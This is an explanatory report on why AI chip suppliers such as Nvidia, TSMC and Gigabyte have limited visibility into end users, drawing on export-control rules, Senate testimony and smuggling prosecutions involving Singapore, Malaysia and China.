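# How resale, cloud rental and smuggling limit what AI chip suppliers can see about end use

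## How does an AI chip reach the people who use it?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many done at once. Developers use accelerators to train models and then run them for users. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

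The companies that design AI chips often do not know where their chips go or what they are used for, even though a handful of firms design nearly all of them and a large model needs thousands. A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone runs a model on it, and its final user may never have owned it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* records that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

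### From the foundry to the developer

Nvidia designs its GPUs but has no chip factory, so it pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to fabricate them. For Nvidia's accelerators, the foundry is mainly TSMC of Taiwan. Contractors then package each chip with its memory and test it. Nvidia owns the finished product until it sells it, even while a contractor stores it.

Nvidia usually sells its GPUs to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Gigabyte, which install them in servers with the processors, networking, power and cooling they need to run. The server maker then both owns and holds the chips. It sells the servers under a separate contract, to which Nvidia is not a party. Very large cloud companies sometimes buy GPUs directly from Nvidia and hire an integrator to assemble the servers, so the cloud company owns the chips while they are in the integrator's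 factory.

A distributor may buy the server from its maker and resell it to the next buyer. The distributor may store the server for weeks, or it may issue an invoice without ever handling the hardware.

The server then goes to the company that will keep it, very often a cloud company. The largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. They tend to borrow heavily to buy hardware, so a bank can also have a stake in the chip.

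From here on, the company that owns a chip is often not the one that holds it. Many cloud companies rent their buildings from a data-centre landlord, who provides what the trade calls "land, power and shell". The landlord houses the servers and controls access to the building. It has a lease with the cloud company, but it does not own the chips and ordinarily has no contract with Nvidia.

The cloud company then rents out remote access to the accelerators, so the customer uses them over a network and never possesses them. The customer may be the developer who trains the model, or it may build its own service on top and sell computing time to someone else. If the chain includes both a distributor and a reseller of computing time, the developer is two contracts away from the chip's owner and five away from Nvidia.

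A recent case involves most of these parties. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, republished from the Financial Times, describes Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro package the chips for buyers like Aolani. Bankers had agreed to finance the project, but some stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million after the US tightened its rules in November 2026. If the plan had gone through, ByteDance could have used the chips without buying any.

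Nvidia appears at more than one point in the chain. In its quarterly report for the three months to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) disclosed $36 billion of commitments to buy cloud services from "AI clouds" that buy its hardware, so it rents its own chips. The clouds can withdraw that capacity and sell it to others at better rates. Nvidia also guarantees some of its customers' leases. The largest guarantees, which Nvidia capped at $105 billion, concern a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is the landlord and OpenAI the tenant. The chip designer can therefore have a contract with the landlord when it guarantees the lease.

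Accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in that market, follow much the same route. TSMC fabricates AMD's Instinct chips, and AMD sells them to server makers, distributors and large cloud companies. In 2025 AMD bought ZT Systems, which built servers for cloud companies. AMD kept the design engineers and sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer. AMD therefore designs complete server racks but has other companies build them.

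### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia divides its customers into direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers, which buy Nvidia's products from direct customers. In its July 2026 report, Nvidia lists distributors, server manufacturers, system integrators, cloud companies and AI model makers as direct customers. It lists cloud companies and AI model makers as indirect customers too, along with enterprises and public bodies. The same company can be both, buying some of its chips from Nvidia and the rest in servers sold by another company.

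A few direct customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026 (the year to 25 January 2026), lists the largest at 22% of revenue. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives 14% for the second largest. With total revenue of about $216 billion, the largest customer accounted for about $47 billion. The largest customer's share has since fallen. For the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia reported three direct customers above 10% of revenue, at 16%, 15% and 13%. For the quarter to October 2026, Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) gives the top three as 14%, 11% and 11%.

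Nvidia does not name these companies, and the percentages give little information about end use. Libnanews points out that a direct buyer may be a server builder that supplies many operators, so the top three buyers may not be the top three users. If one of them is a contract manufacturer, its 14% could be chips for one hyperscaler or for many neoclouds.

Nvidia has to estimate how much of its revenue comes from indirect customers, and says it does so from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and "other sources". This method is reasonable when a server maker orders a configuration that only one cloud company uses. It must be less reliable for a standard server that a distributor could sell to anyone, but Nvidia publishes no margin of error, so outsiders cannot check. Based on these estimates, Nvidia reports that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more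 of its revenue. These shares cannot be added to those of direct customers, because a chip that goes from a server maker to a cloud company is counted once for each.

Some heavy users fall outside both groups. Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by purchasing cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words. Such a company does not buy the chips it rents, yet Nvidia still traces part of its own sales to that demand. Nvidia evidently knows something about its biggest renters, but it is much less clear whether it knows anything about the small ones.

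The part of Nvidia's business with longer chains between supplier and user is also growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that sales to hyperscalers in the October quarter were $60.1 billion, up 71% from a year earlier. Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises were $47.5 billion, up 195%. Nvidia does not break down the second figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came from neoclouds.

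### The billing address is not the destination

Public debate about where Nvidia's chips go has focused on Singapore and has mixed up several numbers. CNA reports that Nvidia booked US$104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% from the year before. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) calls this external revenue, which excludes transfers within Nvidia. If the subsidiary's accounting year roughly matches the group's, that is nearly half of Nvidia's total revenue. This does not mean that half of Nvidia's chips went to Singapore, because the subsidiary is the seller on paper, and Nvidia also records some of its Taiwan and China revenue there.

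A customer's billing address may not show where the chips go. According to International Business Times UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Nvidia said that customers centralise their invoicing there and that the goods almost always go somewhere else.

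The subsidiary's revenue grew 72% to $104 billion, which implies that about $60 billion passed through Nvidia's Singapore books the year before. That year, $23.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue carried a Singapore billing address, and at most $2.6 billion was for goods that Nvidia shipped to Singapore. The years may not line up exactly, but the gaps between the three figures are far too wide for that to matter. Even the last figure describes only where the shipments first arrived, and servers can be moved again afterward.

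In its report for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia switched from sorting revenue by billing address to sorting it by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer had its own line. Nvidia also recast its older figures, so the two methods can be compared for the same quarter. UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting* puts revenue from customers with a Singapore billing address at $10.2 billion, or 22% of the total, for the three months to July 2025. Under the new method, customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for $959 million in that quarter. So at least $9.2 billion of the Singapore billings came from companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China.

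The new table is no better a guide to where chips go. In the quarter to July 2026, the rest-of-the-world line, which includes Europe, Japan, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, made up 1.3% of Nvidia's revenue. Those regions surely receive a larger share of the chips, but their cloud companies buy servers from American and Taiwanese makers, and Nvidia counts the sale where the server maker has its head office. In its annual report, Nvidia adjusts for this in one place, attributing 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers to end customers in the United States and Europe.

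Customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter. Yet Nvidia says shipments of its Hopper-generation data-centre products to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. Gaming cards could account for part of the difference, and so could equipment that Chinese companies received in other countries. Nvidia gives no breakdown that would show what makes up the difference.

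Senators pressed Huang about this at the December hearing. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* quotes him as saying that Nvidia changed its reporting because shareholders would find it more helpful to know where the chips were going. That does not match Nvidia's filing, in which the company warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. Senator Angela Alsobrooks cited the 22% figure, and when Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called that share significant, Huang replied that it "has never been 22 percent". That is very probably true of where chips end up, but it conflicts with the billing figure Nvidia had published.

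It is unclear why Nvidia made the change when it did. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, quotes a financial audit expert who found the timing curious. According to UA.News, Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, thinks public information cannot show whether the change was related to export controls.

### Four things a supplier might want to know

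Much of the confusion over Singapore comes from mixing up four separate questions: who bought the chip, where it is, who controls or rents it, and what it computes. The table applies them to the arrangement that Aolani and ByteDance had planned.

| Question | Answer under the plan | Who would have the record |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer: who bought the chip? | A server maker, then Aolani | Nvidia for the first sale, the server maker for the second |
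| Location: where is it? | The data centre that Aolani uses | Aolani, and the landlord if there is one |
| Control: who rents or operates it? | ByteDance, by remote access | Aolani |
| Workload: what does it compute? | Whatever ByteDance chooses to run | ByteDance, and Aolani only in part |

Nvidia's ordinary sales records cover half of the first row. The company has to get everything below that from somebody else, by asking, by inspecting or through software on the machine.

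Knowing the answer in one row also does not provide the answer in the next. A smuggler can move a server across a border without changing the name of the buyer. A chip can stay in the same rack in Malaysia while a new renter takes it over in an afternoon, and even a perfect record of its location would not show the change. A supplier might know who rents a cluster but not whether the renter is training a new model or using an existing one to answer customers' questions.

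Which row matters depends on the concern. Enforcing a rule against sending chips to China mostly requires knowing their location. Enforcing a rule against Chinese companies renting chips abroad requires knowing who controls the chips. Someone who wants developers to test dangerous models before release needs to know the workload, which is the hardest of the three for the supplier to see.

### Export controls, private conditions and what counts as knowledge

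Governments enforce export controls. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for which destinations and buyers, and companies that ignore its rules risk fines and prosecution. Licences can be very specific. Those for Nvidia's H200 chip allow small amounts to go to particular customers in China, and only after each chip has passed an inspection in the United States.

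A private safety condition is a requirement about safe conduct that a supplier attaches to the sale or support of its chips. No statute backs the condition, but the supplier can enforce it by refusing the next order, withholding support or suing under the contract.

Nvidia has adopted at least one measure close to this. In June 2025 it put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, on a list of companies it would not supply. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.) The US government blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, so for about seventeen months Nvidia was refusing by its own choice. The example is imperfect because the worry behind the refusal was a breach of export law. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites, at least sometimes. Huang told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look at servers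 that were still in their boxes during a site visit. It is unclear whether Nvidia's contracts entitled it to see inside those boxes.

The third example is only a proposal. A supplier would sell accelerators to a cloud company on condition that the company verify its renters' identities and require any renter training a very capable model to submit it to safety tests. Lawyers use "flow-down clause" for a term that a buyer must pass on to its own customers. Nvidia has shown that it can obtain far-reaching promises when it offers something in return. In exchange for Nvidia's guarantees, the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. That condition is commercial and unrelated to safety, but it binds a landlord and a tenant for up to twenty years.

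Whether a supplier has broken US export law often depends on what it knew, and the law defines "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a company has knowledge of a circumstance if it is positively aware that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. Being aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur also counts. The authorities may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it had or wilful avoidance of facts it could have had.

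A supplier therefore cannot avoid committing an offence by refusing to look. But the definition does not make every diverted chip an offence by the supplier. If a server maker sells to a distributor, and the distributor's customer ships the machine to a forbidden buyer, Nvidia may have had no evidence that this would happen. The difficult cases are those where a supplier has seen something odd. If a customer kept boxes shut during a site visit and the supplier went on shipping, the supplier would have to explain how it had interpreted the closed boxes.

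## What can a supplier learn about buyers further down the chain?

Nvidia knows its direct customers because it negotiates with, invoices and delivers to them. It learns about anyone further down the chain only from other companies' paperwork and from whatever contact it has with a machine after the sale.

### Where the information comes from

An end-user statement is a signed form in which a buyer declares who will use the hardware, where and for what. The buyer usually also promises not to pass it on to forbidden destinations. The seller collects the form before shipping, so when Supermicro sells a server to a distributor, Nvidia sees the form only if Supermicro forwards it. But the buyer fills in the form, and a buyer who plans to divert the servers has a strong reason to lie. In *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*, Gao and Hawkins describe a Singapore case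 in which investigators charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the final users of their servers. An honest statement can also go out of date, for example if a cloud company intends to keep its servers but goes bankrupt a year later and its creditors sell them.

Suppliers can also ask distributors and server makers to report what they sold and to whom. These reports can give Nvidia the names of indirect customers, and US investigators evidently expect it to have some of those names. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. But the reports tend to identify only the reporting company's own customer, which may be a reseller, a leasing firm or a shell company. Distributors also have a commercial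 reason to be vague, because a supplier that learns a buyer's name could sell to that buyer directly.

Every GPU, server and rack has a serial number. Nvidia can record which server maker received a GPU, and the server maker can record who bought the finished machine. With both sets of records, an investigator who reads the number off a machine can trace it from Nvidia to the server maker's customer. But the number doesn't show where the machine is until somebody reads it. A smuggler can peel off a label or stick it on other equipment. The GPU also stores its number electronically, but reading that requires access to the running machine.

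A supplier such as Nvidia can learn about end users from repair requests. When a board fails, the company using it has to provide a serial number and a return address, which the supplier can compare with its sales records. However, the request often goes to the server maker or a reseller, and either may fix the machine without telling the supplier where it was. Someone with smuggled servers can also use an independent repair shop or take parts from a spare. A large customer that never reports a failure might look suspicious, since some boards will regularly fail when thousands of GPUs run under heavy load, but this is weak evidence because many honest customers do their own repairs.

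GPUs also need drivers and other software, which Nvidia updates often. A download shows Nvidia a network address and sometimes a customer account, but neither is good evidence of where the chips are. Anyone can get the standard drivers from Nvidia's website, and an engineer can copy one download to thousands of machines. A virtual private network, a relay that hides the user's real address, can make a download in Shanghai appear to come from Malaysia.

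Technical support can reveal more. An engineer who helps a customer with a stalled training run may learn how many GPUs the customer has linked together and roughly what kind of model it is training. Apart from the buyer's own declaration, this is the only one of the usual sources that gives any idea of the workload. The customer still decides what to show, and if the customer is a cloud company, its staff may not know what the renter is running. (Nvidia has recently started requiring customers to use software that tracks chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).)

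On a site visit, the supplier's staff can count machines and read serial numbers, but they need the host's consent and see the building on only one day. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* mentions that Nvidia visited a Malaysian data centre in connection with Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Huang told the senators servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Unopened boxes are therefore normal, and a visitor who cannot open them, as Huang says happened to Nvidia's staff at Megaspeed, cannot tell whether they contain servers. Even a complete inspection would not have identified anyone renting the machines remotely.

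### How far a contract reaches

A contract binds only the companies that agree to it, a principle lawyers call privity. If a server maker diverts chips in breach of its contract with Nvidia, Nvidia can sue the server maker, but it has no contract claim against the distributor that buys from the server maker or the cloud company that buys from the distributor. Some countries, including England and Singapore, let an outsider enforce a benefit that a contract gives it, but even there two companies cannot impose a duty on a third that never agreed to it.

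US re-export rules apply to the chip itself, so they bind whoever holds it, at least in principle, however many times it has changed hands. A private contract condition binds only the company that agreed to it, so a supplier that wants a promise from a company three sales away needs a flow-down clause in every contract along the way. The server maker promises to bind the distributor, the distributor to bind the cloud company, and the cloud company to bind its renters. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the company requires its direct customers to obey export controls and has very little visibility after that, according to Business Today. His account leaves open whether Nvidia also makes those customers bind their own buyers.

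Suppose each company copies the clause into its contract with the next buyer, and the cloud company diverts the servers anyway. Nvidia can act under its contract with the server maker, but the server maker may have kept its promise by passing the clause on. In that case Nvidia has nobody to sue. It would have to persuade the server maker to pursue the distributor, and the distributor to pursue the cloud company, possibly in three different countries. Nvidia would also find it hard to prove a financial loss, because it received full price for the chips.

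The threat to refuse the next order is more useful than a lawsuit, but it too weakens further down the chain. A server maker will take the threat seriously because its business depends on Nvidia. A distributor may be able to get the same servers from another maker. A shell company created for a single purchase won't be deterred, because it doesn't plan to order again.

Information about the end user becomes less reliable as it passes from company to company. Suppose, for illustration, that each company passes it on accurately 80% of the time and that the errors are independent. After three handovers, the supplier has accurate information in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of cases. After five, the figure is 33%. To have accurate information 90% of the time after three handovers, the supplier would need each company to be accurate about 96.5% of the time. If the last buyer reported directly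 to the supplier with the same 80% accuracy, the supplier would have accurate information in 80% of cases. Repair requests and site visits are therefore valuable despite their faults, because they can bypass the companies in between.

Most buyers probably have nothing to hide, so false information will be concentrated in the few supply chains where somebody is concealing the destination. A supplier could have accurate records for 95% of its chips and still be wrong about nearly every chip that was diverted. Asking for more forms would help with careless buyers, but smugglers can falsify the extra forms just as easily.

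### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack made by Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, was in a Shanghai data centre. It contained 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules restrict from export to China. *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, in The Straits Times, says Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The data centre is linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), from the minor outlet NewsBricks, adds that a local company had pledged the rack as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million.

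At a press conference three days later, Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, said the serial numbers matched equipment the company had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* identifies the equipment as a GB300 NVL72 system and reports that Gigabyte had shipped it as a sample unit with the required export permits. The customer had signed an anti-diversion agreement.

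The Rakyat Post reports that the agreement banned resale to restricted destinations, while NewsBricks reports that it banned any resale. If the first report is right, the customer could have sold the rack to another Malaysian company without breaking the agreement, and the new owner would not have made any commitment to Gigabyte.

Gigabyte said the rack should not have ended up in Shanghai and it did not know how it got there. It has asked the customer to explain and says it will stop shipments if it finds a breach, but it has not named the customer. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer after sending the rack, so it was apparently still treating them as an ordinary buyer.

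Once someone had found the rack's serial numbers, Gigabyte took at most three days to match them to a sale. But the sale was about a year old by then, and Gigabyte could identify only the first buyer, because nobody who handled the rack afterward had any reason to report to it. Neither Gigabyte nor Nvidia had started the search. The numbers became visible because somebody in China borrowed money against the rack and a reporter read the paperwork, so a more cautious owner could have avoided this exposure by not borrowing.

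A borrower can list collateral that it does not have, so a loan document is slightly weaker evidence than seeing the rack. But Gigabyte's match makes it unlikely that the rack was simply invented, and the company has not disputed that it is in Shanghai. Other AI equipment may be there too. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that firms linked to Alice Huang had used to raise finance, much of it listed at the same data centre. Some of that equipment may be legal.

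As of 30 November, Gigabyte said neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. According to NewsBricks, Liu said the Malaysian customer was not one of the companies Washington had blacklisted along with Megaspeed the week before. The Straits Times reports that Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, but shipping records reviewed by Reuters list a Gigabyte unit among the suppliers of Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

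Gigabyte had already told its customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. It now plans to check more closely where buyers come from and who their shareholders are. These checks might expose a front company, but they would do little to stop a genuine Malaysian business from reselling a rack of servers.

### "Our customers' customers' customer"

Huang told the Senate on 3 December that Nvidia's chips reached China through later buyers. "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," he said, according to The Korea Times. The Gigabyte rack fits that description almost exactly. Gigabyte buys from Nvidia, the Malaysian company bought from Gigabyte, and whoever took the rack to Shanghai was at least one step further down the chain, unless the Malaysian company moved it there itself.

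Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026) reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there were "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia was learning about the affiliates of Megaspeed, a company it had long since stopped supplying, "through media reports, just as you are".

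Lawmakers from both parties doubted that Nvidia's ignorance was innocent. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after a closed session. Two days later, at the Senate hearing, the Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang she did not know "whether it is willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Huang insists that Nvidia complied with export law and never knowingly diverted chips. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas but does not view it as a target, according to an unnamed source cited by KIOS.

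Huang's description of the chain is believable, and the rack in Shanghai supports it, but his description also weakens Nvidia's earlier assurances. Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Huang that he had claimed there was "no evidence of any chip diversion" when newspapers were already reporting it. Reuters, for example, had found in April 2024 that Chinese entities were getting restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. If Nvidia sees very little beyond its direct customers, it will rarely come across evidence of diversion, so its lack of evidence was a weak reason to think diversion wasn't happening.

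Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them and would not do so. This narrow denial doesn't cover Nvidia's customers' customers. It is also limited to what Nvidia believed, and the legal test for knowledge is broader than belief. Investigators, who can read Nvidia's internal records, would have to determine whether it met that test.

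It is not entirely clear who at Nvidia was responsible for assessing the warning signs as a whole. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Tim Teter, the general counsel, as responsible for export compliance, and that Teter told them he was not in charge of it. But Huang said Teter had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

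### Malaysia asks for the names

Governments of countries that the chips pass through often know even less than the suppliers. On 30 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer (KYC) records, according to The Rakyat Post. Sellers use KYC checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Johari wanted the records so that the authorities could monitor end use and prevent re-exports.

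The next day he told Parliament that he had also asked the United States for a list. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes him as saying, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its rules without that information, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*.

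Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment involving Nvidia chips, according to Johari's predecessor, Tengku Zafrul Aziz. Zafrul was dealing with the servers from the Singapore fraud case, and investigators had found no evidence that they ever reached the Malaysian data centre meant to receive them. Johari still had no list of importers twenty months later.

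Nvidia could probably supply only part of a list of Malaysian buyers. Many of the machines in Malaysia contain GPUs that Nvidia sold to server makers, so its invoices would list Dell, Supermicro or Gigabyte as the customer. It would know the Malaysian buyers from partner reports and site visits, if at all. Gigabyte knows which company received the rack that went to Shanghai, but Nvidia may not. A fuller list would have to combine the records of the server makers and their distributors, and much of the information in the know-your-customer (KYC) files would still come from the buyers themselves.

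Malaysia could do more with an incomplete list of names than Nvidia can. Its officials could check the names against customs declarations and company registers, and could use state powers to inspect buildings whose owners would turn Nvidia away. However, The Rakyat Post reports that the government has admitted it lacks specific laws to stop people from physically re-exporting chips.

### The view from the foundry

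TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and many other designers, has had the same problem. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. US export controls had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC notified the US authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei*.

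Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips of the matching design and that they likely ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, has called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. TSMC and Sophgo deny that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

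TSMC told investors in its annual report for 2024 that its role "inherently limits our visibility" into who uses the final products and how. TSMC has the complete design of everything it makes, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), when it wrote new rules for foundries, explained why a foundry may still not know what a chip can do. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design files. Even with permission, an engineer can find it hard to judge a chip's performance from the design. The customer may also misstate that performance, or have another company package the chip into a more powerful product after it leaves the foundry.

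BIS had earlier told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, as a warning sign. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed export-control limits, so a customer could order a design just below the threshold. The 2025 rule relies on facts that are easier to check. Unless an exemption applies, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip, so it can no longer ship the chip just because it knows nothing suspicious about the customer.

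TSMC and Gigabyte both learned of the apparent diversion from outsiders, after the chips had reached China. TSMC's chips were easier to trace, because a custom design normally belongs to one customer and any sample can be matched to whoever ordered it. Nvidia sells the same GPU to many companies, so an investigator needs the serial number of the particular machine. In both cases the records led only to the first buyer. TSMC could identify Sophgo as the customer, but could not tell from its order records how the chips got from Sophgo to Huawei.

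A year later, in October 2025, TechInsights still found TSMC-made parts in samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The parts may well have come from existing stock. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a fine or settlement since.

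Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter in which Moolenaar complained that a May 2025 announcement by the Trump administration had made it unclear whether the foundry rule still applied in full, though he said foundries had generally complied anyway. BIS tightened the presumption on 19 November 2026, and designers with Chinese parent companies can no longer avoid it by having TSMC verify that a chip falls below the limits.

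*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites two people who say TSMC has told staff to halt the affected orders unless the customer gets a US licence. The guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders that come through intermediaries outside China. TSMC says only that it will comply with the rules. The stricter checks also seem to be slowing legitimate business. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a report that TSMC is holding some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it reviews their compliance.

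## How have AI servers been smuggled through Southeast Asia?

Since February 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged more than twenty people over deals in AI servers and chips. In most of the alleged schemes, a company based where no US licence is required orders the servers and claims that it will use them itself, and somebody then sends them on to China. Courts have not yet tested most of these accusations. The charges in Singapore are for allegedly lying to suppliers and do not depend on whether the servers reached China.

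### One order, as charged

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026) reprints the department's step-by-step account of a single order.

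In January 2024, prosecutors say, Lui emailed a conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted to buy 70 servers with restricted GPUs. He attached an export compliance form indicating that the company knew US law limited where the servers could go. Later that month he ordered 27 of the servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or $282,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia H100s.

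Lui and a co-conspirator then had the 27 servers shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Exporters needed a licence to send this hardware to China but not to Malaysia. In March 2024, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

Much of the paperwork for this order could have been accurate. The servers did go to Kuala Lumpur, and the packing list described them as servers with export-controlled GPUs. The alleged lie was about the end user and the final destination, which the manufacturer could not have checked by looking at the crates. The compliance form recorded only that the Malaysian buyer knew the law. Such a form may help a prosecutor prove intent years later, but it is not evidence of where a server is going.

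If the charge is true, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official about a re-export roughly two and a half years before the indictment. Prosecutors have not publicly named the official or explained why the co-conspirator sent the email.

The payments were also unusual. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipment companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by carrying other people's cargo, so payments of that size from two of them should have looked odd to a bank. The manufacturer would have seen only its own customer's payment. In other cases, money has come straight from China. In one, over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, the Department of Justice traced more than $50 million in wire transfers back to China.

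It is unclear who the final buyers were. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government", but the department mentioned only a China-based buyer in its account of the 27 servers. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment.

### The documented cases

The American rows in the table below are based on Justice Department material, including *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The Singapore details come from The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, Reuters' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* and Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) describes the Taiwanese charges. Outlook India and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* cover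 the Malaysian seizures.

| Date and place | Accused | Alleged route | Quantity | Value | Check that failed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to July 2026, Singapore | Four people and four companies | Suppliers to Singapore, then Malaysia; final destination unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Buyers' claims about the end user | Charged; no pleas by early July 2026 |
| March 2026, United States | Three people tied to Supermicro | United States to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, then China | Not stated | At least $510 million diverted; about $2.5 billion bought | End-user papers | Charged; one a fugitive as of March 2026 |
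| June 2026, Malaysia | Suspected syndicate, unnamed | Undisclosed | 72 servers | Not given separately | Unknown | Seized |
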